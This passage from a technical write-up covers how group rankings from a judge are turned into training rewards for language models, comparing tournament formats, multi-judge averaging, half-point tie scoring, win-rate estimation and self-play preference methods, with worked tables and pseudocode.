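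The results have no error bars, so differences of a point or two should be treated with caution. Wang and colleagues report that removing cycles added 1.9 points with the larger judge. If that gain refers to the run that scored 40.0%, eight votes without cycle removal scored 38.1%, below the 38.7% from single votes. That drop is more likely due to chance variation between training runs than to harm from the extra votes.

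### Tournaments

A tournament saves judge calls by leaving out most of the pairs. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five formats on travel-planning tasks, using groups of eight attempts. The judge read each pair in both orders and added up the scores, so every comparison took two calls. The table gives the trained model's win rate against reference solutions from strong commercial models, which was 16.4% before this training.

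| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (equal records meet, three rounds) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination (out after two defeats) | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

In the seeded knockout, the policy writes one attempt at temperature zero as an anchor. The judge compares the seven other attempts with it, and a program seeds all eight from the results. The strongest seed then meets the weakest, and so on, until one attempt remains. Attempts eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores. The final reward depends only on place and falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

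Seeding matters because a random draw puts the two best of eight attempts in the same half of the bracket three times in seven, and one of them is then eliminated before the final, however good the judge is. The seeded knockout needs half as many comparisons as comparing every pair in a group of eight, and a quarter as many in a group of sixteen. The two methods gave practically equal results, but the test had only 250 tasks, which gives a win rate near 30% a standard error of about 3 points. The seeded knockout's advantage over double elimination could therefore be chance.

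In the main experiments, the seeded knockout reached a win rate of 41.8% on travel planning, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores. On research tasks, it reached 64.3% compared with 25.2%, counting only tasks on which the model produced a valid answer. Ranking does not account for all of this gain, because the tournament judge also saw the reasoning and tool use, while the judge for Zhang and colleagues' GRPO baseline saw only the final answer.

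In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used unseeded knockout tournaments to train a model to write research reports. They shuffled the eight reports in each group, gave one point per win, and repeated the tournament up to eight times with new draws. They then rescaled the total points so that the best report in the group got 1 and the worst got 0. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data.

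| Reward | Judge calls per group | Training time | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.33 | 55.04 |

After one pass, three tournaments beat comparing all pairs by 6 points with a quarter fewer calls, but after two passes they gave the worst result in the table. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how many tournaments are best. After two passes, a method that scored every report separately on each criterion reached 50.71, about the same as all pairs. The tournaments also had almost no advantage on a medical benchmark, where they scored between 51.05 and 52.54 and all pairs scored 51.69.

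The judge can also read four reports at a time and keep two, which suits groups that don't fit into one prompt. A tournament of eight reports takes three calls. Repeating it eight times takes 24 calls and gave the best result after two passes, 55.09.

Knockout points take fewer comparisons than the win rate over all pairs, but they also space the answers differently. With a perfect judge and endless random draws, the best of eight answers would average 3 points, the second-best 1.43, the third-best 1 and the worst 0. After rescaling to a 0–1 range, the second-best answer gets 0.48, whereas its win rate over all pairs would be 0.86. *Tournament-GRPO* rewards the best answer far more than the rest, and this spacing may account for some of the difference between it and all-pairs comparison. ArenaRL avoids the effect by turning the result into places before assigning rewards.

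### Several judges

Having different judges rank the same candidates reduces the influence of any one judge's habits. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a model that controls robots and smart devices. Each judge sorts all the candidates into tiers. A program converts each ranking to scores between 0 and 1, averages them across judges, and ranks the candidates again by the average, keeping any ties. It then assigns evenly spaced rewards from 1 for first place to 0.3 for last.

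Each judge's scores come from the formula (K − r)/(K − 1), where r is the candidate's place, or the average of the tied places. Suppose judge 1 returns {A}, {B, C}, {D}, judge 2 returns {B}, {A}, {C}, {D}, and the judges have equal weight.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1's scores | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge 2's scores | 0.667 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Average | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.417 | 0 |
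| Place in the second ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score from that place | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Final reward | 1 | 0.767 | 0.533 | 0.3 |

The second ranking discards the size of the gaps. A and B were only 0.083 apart because the judges disagreed about which was better, but they end up 0.333 apart. The final rewards would be the same if both judges had ranked the answers A, B, C, D, so the training signal no longer shows whether the judges agreed.

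The second ranking also makes the rewards jump when the judges' weights change. If judge 2's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, A and B tie with an average of 0.8. With any higher weight, B comes first. A's average changes very little, but its score from the second ranking falls from 1 to 0.833 at the tie and then to 0.667. Rounding errors can also split an exact tie, so the program should treat averages that differ by less than a small tolerance as equal.

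Li and colleagues did not test the ranking reward separately from the rest of their system, so their results don't show whether the second ranking helps.

### When to average and when to rank first

Averaging is the better default when every judge, or every repeated call, has ranked the whole group. The average preserves the difference between a clear preference and a divided one, and the first conversion to ranks has already put all judges on the same scale. Strong disagreement brings the averages closer together, so without standardisation the group has less influence on the update, which is usually desirable. GRPO's standardisation restores the overall spread but keeps the relative gaps.

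Forming a consensus ranking first makes sense when the raw totals aren't comparable. In a single knockout, a good answer may have one point because it met the best answer early, so averaging the totals would favor answers that happened to face weaker opponents. A consensus ranking is also useful when the trainer has chosen a spacing between places and wants to use it in every group. However, it gives narrow and clear preferences equal weight, so the trainer should keep exact ties and might also treat very close averages as ties.

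### Missing and unreadable rankings

Judges sometimes leave out an answer, list one twice or return text that a program can't read. A ranking is valid only if every answer appears exactly once. Putting a missing answer last would lower the policy's score because of the judge's mistake, and scoring only the remaining answers would change what each place means. Li and colleagues therefore discard the whole ranking if it is invalid and divide its weight among the other judges in proportion to their own weights. With judges weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, discarding the third judge's ranking raises the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375.

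If no valid ranking remains, they use the other parts of the reward, such as a score for reasoning quality. A trainer without other rewards can request a new ranking with the answers in a different order, and skip the group if that fails too. Li and colleagues also skip the ranking and the update when every candidate in a group fails a basic check, because the best of several unusable answers would otherwise get a positive advantage.

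If the call comparing answer A with a weak answer fails, dividing A's wins by the number of successful comparisons understates A's quality, because an easy win is missing. The best remedy is to repeat the call, and giving each answer half a point is a reasonable fallback. Trainers should also record which groups fail most often, because if long answers cause most of the failures, discarding those groups unintentionally removes long answers from training.

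## Counting wins and half-wins

Once a trainer has a valid ranking of the group, simple arithmetic turns it into scores. Each answer earns one point for every answer it beats, half a point for every answer it ties with and nothing for every answer it loses to.

For each answer, let b be the number of answers in lower tiers and c the number of other answers in its own tier. The half-point score is

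$$s = \frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}c}{K-1}$$

Each answer has K−1 opponents, so s is the share of the available points that it earned. Subtracting 0.5 gives the centred score. Jia and colleagues use this formula as their default. In pseudocode:

```
function centred_scores(tiers):          # best tier first
    K = number of answers in all tiers
    if K < 2: return 0 for every answer
    b = K
    for tier in tiers:
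        b = b - size(tier)               # answers in lower tiers
        c = size(tier) - 1               # others in this tier
        for answer in tier:
            score[answer] = (b + c/2) / (K - 1) - 0.5
    return score
```

A group of one needs its own rule because the score's denominator, K−1, is then zero. Jia and colleagues give a lone answer a reward of 0, so the ranking neither strengthens nor weakens it. Setting the half-point score to 0 and then subtracting 0.5 would be a mistake, because the lone answer would get −0.5, the same score as an answer that lost every comparison.

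The table works through the ranking {A}, {B, C}, {D}. The last two columns belong to other formulas that lead to the same scores.

| Answer | b | c | Half-point score | Centred score | Average place from the bottom | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −3 |

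If six answers form the tiers {A, B}, {C}, {D, E, F}, the centred scores are 0.4 for A and B, 0.1 for C, and −0.3 for D, E and F. A and B score below the maximum because they tied with each other. C is in the middle tier but scores above zero because it beat three answers and lost to two.

### Why the mean is always 0.5

Every pair of answers hands out exactly one point, split either 1–0 or ½–½. A group of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the scores add up to

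$$\sum_i s_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\cdot\frac{K(K-1)}{2} = \frac{K}{2}$$

Dividing by K gives a mean of exactly 0.5, whatever the pattern of ties, so the program can subtract a constant instead of estimating the mean. Jia and colleagues calculate the group's mean and subtract it, which gives the same result.

Subtracting the constant has the small practical advantage of exposing incomplete rankings. If the judge leaves out an answer and a bug lets the ranking through while K still counts that answer, the centred scores won't add up to zero, and a simple check will catch the error. Subtracting the calculated mean would hide the error, because the scores would add up to zero anyway.

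The proof also covers vote shares, because the two shares in each pair add up to one.

### Average ranks and net wins

The half-point score is a rescaled average rank. Counting from the bottom, an answer with b answers below it and c level with it shares the places from b+1 to b+c+1. Their average is R = b + 1 + c/2, so

$$s = \frac{R-1}{K-1}$$

A trainer can therefore use any statistics library that gives tied values their average rank.

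The score is also a rescaled count of wins minus losses. An answer with b wins and c ties has K−1−b−c losses, so its wins minus losses come to 2b + c − (K−1). Dividing by K−1 gives 2s − 1, the formula Yu uses, which is twice the centred score. The factor of two cancels if the optimiser standardises the scores. Otherwise it doubles the update, so anyone who copies a learning rate from another implementation should check that implementation's scale.

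In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) applied the same count to game playing, where a program chooses a move by simulating many continuations. They replaced each move's average reward with its average chance of beating the other available moves, counting a tie as half a win.

### What the score estimates

An answer's score in one group depends on which other answers were sampled, but its average over many groups reflects the answer's win rate against the current policy. For an answer y, this win rate, w(y), is the probability that y beats a fresh sample from the policy for the same prompt, plus half the probability that the two tie.

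Yu's first lemma states that the half-point score is an unbiased estimate of this win rate, and the proof is short. Fix one answer. If the policy samples all K answers independently, the other K−1 are independent draws from the policy, and each comparison earns w(y) points on average. The half-point score is the average of K−1 such comparisons, so its expected value is also w(y):

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i \mid y_i] = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} w(y_i) = w(y_i)$$

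An answer's expected score doesn't depend on the group size, although small groups give noisier estimates of it. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers to a prompt are good, 50% are fair and 30% are poor, and the judge scores answers of the same quality as ties.

| Quality | Share of answers | Win rate | Expected centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Fair | 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
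| Poor | 30% | 0.15 | −0.35 |

A good answer beats the 80% of answers that are fair or poor and ties with the other 20%, so it scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 on average. In a single group of four, a fair answer can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on its three opponents.

The average update is therefore the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. The copy has to be frozen because a policy's win rate against itself is always 0.5, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Each step makes the policy slightly better at beating the version that generated the samples, but the next step's opponent is a frozen copy of the updated policy. The average score therefore stays at 0.5 however much the policy improves.

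If every answer has a fixed quality, this moving target leads the policy toward the best answers. Yu proves that the average update stops only when all the answers the policy still gives are equally good. If they are worse than the best possible answer, a small probability of a better one is enough to restart improvement. But the share of the best answers may fall along the way. For example, a policy might give 5% good, 70% fair and 25% poor answers, and have one adjustable parameter for each quality. Good answers have by far the highest score, but fair ones appear fourteen times as often and so are reinforced more often. At first, the fair answers' share grows so quickly that it reduces the good answers' share slightly as well as the poor ones'. In a random search over 200,000 combinations of policies and rewards, Yu found such a dip in 3.2% of cases. Ordinary rewards can also cause this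 dip.

### When the estimate is off

The lemma requires independent samples, a condition not quite met by a group that includes one answer generated at temperature zero, like the anchor in a seeded knockout. Filtering the answers before ranking them also changes what the score means. Jia and colleagues rank only correct answers, so their score estimates the win rate against the policy's *correct* answers.

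A correct answer also gets a ranking reward only if at least one of the other seven is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1−p)⁷. That is 99% for p = 0.5 but 52% for p = 0.1, so the ranking signal for a correct answer is on average about half as strong on the harder problem. Yu derives the same kind of factor for multi-step tasks, where few attempts may still be running near the end of an episode.

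The effect of a judge's errors depends on which comparisons it gets wrong. If the judge reverses each verdict with probability ε, regardless of the answers, the expected centred score shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so an error rate of 25% halves it. The expected scores stay in the correct order, but the noise in each comparison doesn't shrink with them. In Yu's LunarLander simulation, random errors at this rate cut the average final reward from 262 to 70. With about the same share of errors, the reward was 258 when the errors occurred between nearly equal attempts, and 250 when they came from a preference for whichever attempt the judge saw first. Such position bias cancels out on average only if the order in which the judge sees the answers doesn't depend on the answers themselves, so the trainer should shuffle the order.

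### Where the idea comes from

Using the win rate against one's own policy as a reward comes from research on preferences that no single score can represent. If preferences form a cycle, a reward model must still rank one of the answers first. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Swamy, Dann and colleagues instead looked for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which social choice theorists call the minimax winner. This policy always gives the answer that beats all others if there is one, and in a cycle of three it gives each answer a third of the time.

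Swamy and colleagues proved that a single model is enough to find this policy, which avoids training two models against each other, a process that tends to be unstable. Because the game is symmetric, two players that start out identical and learn by the same rule remain identical, so a single policy can play against its own samples. For tasks with prompts, their algorithm samples at least two answers per prompt and scores each one by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of opponents, as Yu later did.

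The researchers tested that version on simulated robots and small choice problems, but not on language models. For the robots, they compared each attempt with a queue of recent attempts. A queue works only if every attempt is at the same task, so a language model needs several answers to each prompt. In problems with three options and cyclic preferences, the method found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a learned reward model usually settled on one option. When the researchers reversed some preferences at random, the method matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, because a reward model averages out part of the noise.

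The basic guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training, and the final policy may be far from that average. In one experiment, a simulated ant walked across a plane, and the preferences always favoured an end point a little further round a circle. The ant's end point kept circling during training, so only the average over time was balanced. A developer who releases the last checkpoint of a language model can't rely on the guarantee if the judge's preferences are strongly cyclic.

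Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, brought a closely related method to language models. They started from a classic rule for repeated games, which multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its win rate. Taking logarithms gives a target for every sampled answer:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} \approx \eta\left(\hat{w}(y)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

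Here ŵ is the win rate estimated from the K samples, and η sets the step size. With η = 1, an answer with a win rate of 0.9 should become about 1.5 times as likely, and one with a win rate of 0.5 should stay equally likely. The trainer fits the model to these targets by least squares. Wu and colleagues show that this is closely related to a policy gradient with the win rate as the reward and ½ as the baseline.

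Their estimate divides by K instead of K−1. If each answer is counted as tying with itself, subtracting ½ gives (K−1)/K times the centred score. In the four-answer example, A would get 0.375 instead of 0.5. The order is the same, but the scale depends slightly on the group size.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using 60,000 prompts and a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters. The trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 38.8% after correcting for answer length. The method beat repeated rounds of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so training can widen that gap without making the winner more likely. Wu and colleagues' method avoids this by giving each answer its own target.

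Later work found weaknesses in the method. *RSPO* (2025) warns that over many rounds the policy can drift far from its starting model, towards answers that a small judge assesses inaccurately, and adds a penalty for this drift. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that a win rate's distance from 0.5 is uncalibrated, and adjusts it based on how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

### Why the opponent matters

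A win rate refers to a particular opponent. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) asked which measures of a model rest on preference data alone. They required that, with only one prompt, one answer and one opponent, the measure rise with the probability that the answer wins. They also required that each comparison count in proportion to how often its prompt, answer and opponent occur. They proved that only a win rate against a stated opponent meets both conditions, although the measure may first apply an increasing function to each pair's winning probability. Applying a nonlinear function after averaging over an answer's opponents breaks the second condition, so a trainer who reshapes finished half-point scores in this way is no longer maximising a win rate in this sense.

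The theorem supports the win rate as a goal but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, methods that optimise the win rate directly did worse than the theory suggested, because they were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

The choice of opponent doesn't affect which of two answers scores higher if the judge has one consistent order for all possible answers. The better answer beats every opponent that the worse one beats, so its win rate is at least as high. The order is also the same for every opponent under the Bradley–Terry model.

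When people's preferences differ, the order in which answers rank can depend on the opponent they are compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers and two equally common types of user, where preferences within each type follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| | Type 1's reward | Type 2's reward | Average |
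|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second answer | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two answers have almost equal win rates. If the third answer makes up 2% of the opponents and the other two share the rest equally, the second answer has the higher win rate. At 4%, the first answer does. In self-play the mix of opponents changes with every update, so the ranking of two answers can reverse even though neither the users nor the answers have changed.

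Win rates can also favour an answer that few people strongly prefer. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but medium summaries have a higher win rate against an even mix of all three lengths (0.502, compared with 0.499 for each of the others). This happens because making a preference stronger has little effect on the win rate once the preference is strong enough to decide the comparison.

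### A gamble that usually wins

Strength matters most when an option fails rarely but badly. Take Yu's choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, and suppose that the policy chooses the gamble with probability q. The win rates against the policy are

$$w_{\text{gamble}} = 0.9 - 0.4q, \qquad w_{\text{safe}} = 0.5 - 0.4q$$

The gamble leads by 0.4 whatever q is, so training makes it more likely until the policy always gambles. By then, the policy's average reward has fallen from 0 to −1.1. The formula doesn't include the size of the loss, so a loss of 20 million would lead to the same policy.

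GRPO with the actual rewards accounts for the loss, but standardisation limits its effect. In a group of eight with four safe choices and four gambles, all four gambles succeed 66% of the time, and each gamble then gets an advantage of 1 while each safe choice gets −1. If exactly one gamble fails, it gets −2.64, the three successful gambles get 0.46 each, and the safe choices get 0.31 each. A far larger loss would barely change these advantages, because no standardised advantage in a group of eight can fall below −√7, or about −2.65. The table shows the average over all outcomes.

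| Advantage | Gamble | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centred score | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| GRPO, standardised rewards | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| Rewards minus the group mean | −0.55 | 0.55 |

The calculation matches Yu's runs with five options, in which standardised GRPO made the same wrong choice as comparisons did. But on tasks without such a trap, subtracting the mean alone, which keeps the magnitudes, failed in 2 of 20 runs when the rewards had occasional extreme values, and in 6 of 20 when Yu multiplied all rewards by 1,000. Comparisons succeeded in all of those runs.

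The win rate also gives no extra weight to rare large gains. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe one move that earned 0.1, 1 and 0.1 in three simulations and another that earned 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but the second wins two thirds of the comparisons. They still consider the win rate an advantage in many games. In a platform game, a program that averages rewards often won't jump over a gap, because a few simulated deaths outweigh many successful jumps, but a program that counts wins will jump if jumping usually turns out better.

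A language model faces this gamble only if it can't tell its failures from its successes in advance. If the judge recognises that a piece of medical advice is dangerous, that answer loses to a cautious one, gets a low score, and becomes less likely with training. But suppose the same confident style produces nine slightly better answers and one dangerous one, and the model can't predict which it is writing. The updates then strengthen the style, which makes the dangerous answers more likely too. A trainer who worries about such cases needs a separate penalty for dangerous answers, large enough to outweigh the wins and applied where standardisation can't shrink it.

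## Deciding how ties are scored

Giving each tied answer half a point is one of the rules in use. The choice of rule hardly matters if only one pair ties in a group of eight, but it matters a lot if the judge puts most of the group in one tier.

### Five rules applied to one ranking

Suppose six answers are ranked in the tiers {A}, {B}, {C, D, E, F}. The table shows each answer's score under five rules, with the group's mean subtracted.

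| Rule | A | B | C, D, E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-points | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 each |
| Evenly spaced tiers | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 each |
| Wins only | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 each |
| Best shared rank | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 each |
| Random tie-breaking | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 in random order |

Counting only wins treats a tie as a loss. Using the best shared rank puts all four tied answers in third place, as in a sports table, so it treats a tie as a win. Random tie-breaking shuffles the tied answers and scores them as if the judge had ranked them strictly.

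The rules differ in which tier's size determines the gap between two neighbouring tiers. Counting only wins makes the gap equal to the size of the lower tier divided by K−1, so B leads the four answers below it by 0.8. Using the best shared rank replaces the lower tier's size with the upper tier's, so B leads by only 0.2. Half-points use the average of the two sizes, so B leads by 0.5.

Counting wins therefore favours a rare good answer, while giving tied answers the best shared rank mainly penalises a rare bad one. Half-points are neutral, because reversing the whole ranking only reverses the sign of every score. A trainer may have good reasons to emphasise the top or the bottom of the list, but choosing the spacing between ranks is a better way to do this than using a tie rule, whose effect depends on how many answers happened to tie.

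The other two counting rules also lack the half-point score's fixed mean of 0.5. In the example, the mean before centring is 0.3 for wins only and 0.7 for the best shared rank. Subtracting 0.5 from the best shared rank would leave C, D, E and F with 0.1 each, and training would make all six answers more likely. Anyone using either rule therefore has to calculate each group's mean.

Evenly spaced tiers ignore tier sizes altogether. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use this spacing in one version of their method, RLRR, with the reward

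$$\frac{r_{\max}-r}{r_{\max}-1}$$

where r is the answer's rank, counted from 1 for the best, and r_max is the last rank in the group. If r numbers the tiers, three tiers get 1, 0.5 and 0. This makes sense if the tiers work like grades, so that each step down means about the same loss of quality.

The weakness of evenly spaced tiers is that a distinction among poor answers changes the scores of good ones. If the judge now ranks F below C, D and E, A still beats the other five answers and B still beats four, so their half-point scores stay at 0.5 and 0.3. With evenly spaced tiers, A drops from 0.75 to 0.56 because the group now has four tiers instead of three.

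The formula also fails when all answers tie, because r_max is then 1 and the reward is zero divided by zero. RLRR's ranking model avoids the problem by returning a strict order of four answers at a time. If the judge can declare ties, the program has to set the scores to zero when all answers tie.

In training, Jia and colleagues got slightly better results with half-points than with evenly spaced tiers. All four conversions they tried came within 1.5 percentage points of each other, so this is weak evidence for either rule.

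### Averaging over the possible orders

In the example, the four scores that random tie-breaking assigns have an average of −0.2, the same as the half-point result. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) uses the same kind of average to define weights for ties in a family of optimisation methods that includes evolution strategies. Each candidate solution gets a weight that depends on the share of candidates ahead of it. Tied candidates each get the average of the weights they would receive over all possible orders of the tied candidates.

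When the weights fall linearly from 0.5 to −0.5, this definition gives (K−1)/K times the centred score. It also works for any other spacing. For example, if the top three of six places have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, then C, D, E and F, which share places three to six, each get 0.25, the average of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

A program that calculated weights from the tied items' average place, 4.5, would give each of them 0, and the group's weights would add up to 2 instead of 3. Averaging the weights keeps the total the same for every pattern of ties, so the trainer can still centre the scores with a constant.

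### How much ties weaken the signal

Ties bring the scores closer together. The variance of the half-point scores in a group is

$$\frac{(K^3-K)-\sum (t^3-t)}{12K(K-1)^2}$$

where t runs over the sizes of the tiers. An answer alone in its tier adds nothing to the sum, because 1³ − 1 is zero.

The formula follows from splitting the variance of a strict ranking into two parts, the differences between tiers and the differences within them. When t neighbouring answers are strictly ranked, their scores have a variance of (t²−1)/(12(K−1)²). A tie replaces these scores with their average, which removes the variance within the tier. In the six-answer example, K³−K is 210 and the tier of four subtracts 60, which leaves a variance of 0.083 instead of 0.117. Breaking the ties at random restores the missing 0.033, but all of that added variance is noise.

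The table applies the formula to a group of eight.

| Tiers | Variance | Share of the variance without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate answers | 0.107 | 100% |
| One tied pair, six separate answers | 0.106 | 99% |
| Four tied pairs | 0.102 | 95% |
| Two tiers of four | 0.082 | 76% |
| One answer ahead of seven tied | 0.036 | 33% |
| All eight tied | 0 | 0% |

Because the formula cubes the tier sizes, a few small ties barely reduce the variance, while one large tier removes most of it. This is usually desirable, since a group in which the judge found few differences should have less influence on the policy, but GRPO's standardisation reverses the effect.

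### Groups in which every answer ties

If all answers tie, every centred score is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Only a penalty for drifting from a reference model, if the trainer uses one, still has an effect. Standardising the tied scores would divide zero by zero. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a method for training on uncertain scores, sets the advantages to 0 in this case, while Jia and colleagues add a small constant to the standard deviation.

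Groups in which every answer ties waste the compute used to sample and judge them. They are especially common with verifiers, which give only two rewards. Niu and colleagues found that, on problems of medium difficulty, the share of groups with both correct and incorrect answers fell from about 60% at the start of GRPO training to about 40% near the end.

One response is to discard groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect and keep sampling until the batch is full. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that *APR* (2026) describes in its appendix, does this. The results of Niu and colleagues don't show a consistent benefit. In their two main experiments, DAPO beat GRPO by 0.6 and 1.3 points of average accuracy in mathematics, but in a further comparison it lost on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

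Larger groups also help, because eight answers are less likely than four to be all right or all wrong. In the same study, GRPO's average accuracy was 54.1% with four answers per group, 54.3% with eight and 55.4% with sixteen.

If a trainer drops tied groups without replacing them, the size of the update depends on how the program averages it. If 64 of 128 groups tie, averaging over the other 64 makes the update twice as large as averaging over all 128. Replacing tied groups takes more compute with a ranking judge than with a verifier, because the trainer has to run the judge on a group to find out that it is tied.

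### What a tie can mean

Two answers may tie because they are equally good, because the judge can't detect the difference, or because the judge detects a difference but its scale is too coarse to record it. The scoring rule treats all three cases alike, but they need different remedies.

Equally good answers should get equal scores. Jia and colleagues therefore instruct the judge to give solutions the same rank when they are equally correct and use materially similar reasoning, and not to rank one above another without a clear difference in quality.

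When the judge can't detect a difference, giving it better information sometimes helps. In one of Yu's experiments, a language model ranked descriptions of simulated landings. Early in training, most of these landings ended in a crash. Adding the craft's velocity and whether its legs touched the ground to the descriptions raised accuracy from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes, but accuracy on nearly equal crashes stayed at 53%, barely above chance.

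Ties caused by a coarse scoring scale are the easiest to fix. Scores from 0 to 10 often produce them, and having the judge rank the same answers instead removes most of them.

To find out which cause produced the ties, a trainer can have the judge compare a sample of tied pairs directly, several times each and in both orders. If the judge consistently prefers one answer, the scale was too coarse. If its verdicts split evenly, either the answers are equally good or the judge can't detect the difference, and a stronger judge or a person has to determine which.

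### Forcing a strict order

Some trainers don't let the judge declare ties. On average this changes nothing if the judge decides tied cases at random. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse people who must choose between two answers even when they find them equal. The probability of choosing A is then

$$P(\text{A is better}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

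which is also the average number of half-points that A earns when ties are allowed. For a policy gradient, the only cost of forcing such choices is extra noise.

A reward model trained on forced choices has a further problem, because it underestimates how strong the preferences are. To show this, Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that preferences follow an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967:

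$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Here θ is at least 1 and sets how often ties occur; at 1 there are none. Suppose θ is 5 and A's true score is 1 higher than B's. A then wins 35% of comparisons, B wins 7%, and 58% are ties. If people must choose, they pick A 64% of the time, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices still ranks A above B but estimates the difference as 0.58 instead of 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu also found that models fine-tuned with the tie-aware formula did better, although language models, not people, had labelled the ties in that test.

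*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of training language models on moral arguments, uses the Rao–Kupper model instead of half-points. It estimates each argument's strength from a tournament that allows ties, then subtracts the average strength of the other arguments in the group. It also pulls the estimates towards a neutral value, because an undefeated argument's estimated strength would otherwise grow without limit. The Rao–Kupper model can account for the strength of each opponent, which is useful when answers meet different opponents. In a complete ranking, every answer is compared with all the others, so half-points are simpler and need no correction for opponent strength.

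The main argument against forcing an order is that judges don't break ties at random. In Tripathi and colleagues' study, for example, an assertive tone easily swayed judges when they compared answers directly. Suppose a judge has to rank six equally good answers and puts the longer ones first. The longest gets a centred score of 0.5 and the shortest −0.5, so the policy learns to write longer answers. If the judge instead declares a six-way tie, all six get 0. Allowing ties is therefore the safer default, though it may not bring other benefits. Yu predicted that ties would help a policy escape poor local optima, but a test with 15 random seeds showed no effect.

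In one experiment, putting tied answers in an arbitrary order seemed to help. Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above incorrect ones and ordered the answers within each group at random. This method averaged 37.5% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for GRPO and 38.0% for their trained ranking model.

The gain may come from extra reward for correctness rather than from the random order. RLRR also limits advantages so that a correct answer never gets a substantial negative advantage and an incorrect answer never gets a substantial positive one. If the random version kept these limits, training on a group of eight correct answers would strengthen about half of them and hardly weaken the rest, whereas ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

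### Errors between nearly equal answers

Even a judge that can declare ties will sometimes pick the worse of two close answers. These errors do much less harm than the same number of errors spread across all pairs. In Yu's LunarLander simulation, an error rate of about 25% did severe damage when the errors could fall on any pair, but almost none when they fell mainly on close pairs.

Suppose that, of four answers, A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and D is much worse than the rest. The three pairs among A, B and C are close, and the three pairs that include D are clear. One judge has a 25% chance of getting any pair wrong. Another always gets the clear pairs right but guesses on the close ones. Both get a quarter of the comparisons wrong on average.

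| Average centred score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.5 | 0.167 | −0.167 | −0.5 |
| Errors on any pair | 0.25 | 0.083 | −0.083 | −0.25 |
| Errors on close pairs only | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.5 |

If the judge can make errors on any pair, these errors halve every average score, including D's. The noise remains large, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each answer. In 16% of groups, D wins at least two comparisons and gets a positive score. If the judge guesses only on close pairs, D gets −0.5 every time. The policy learns nothing about the order of A, B and C, but this matters little because they are almost equally good.

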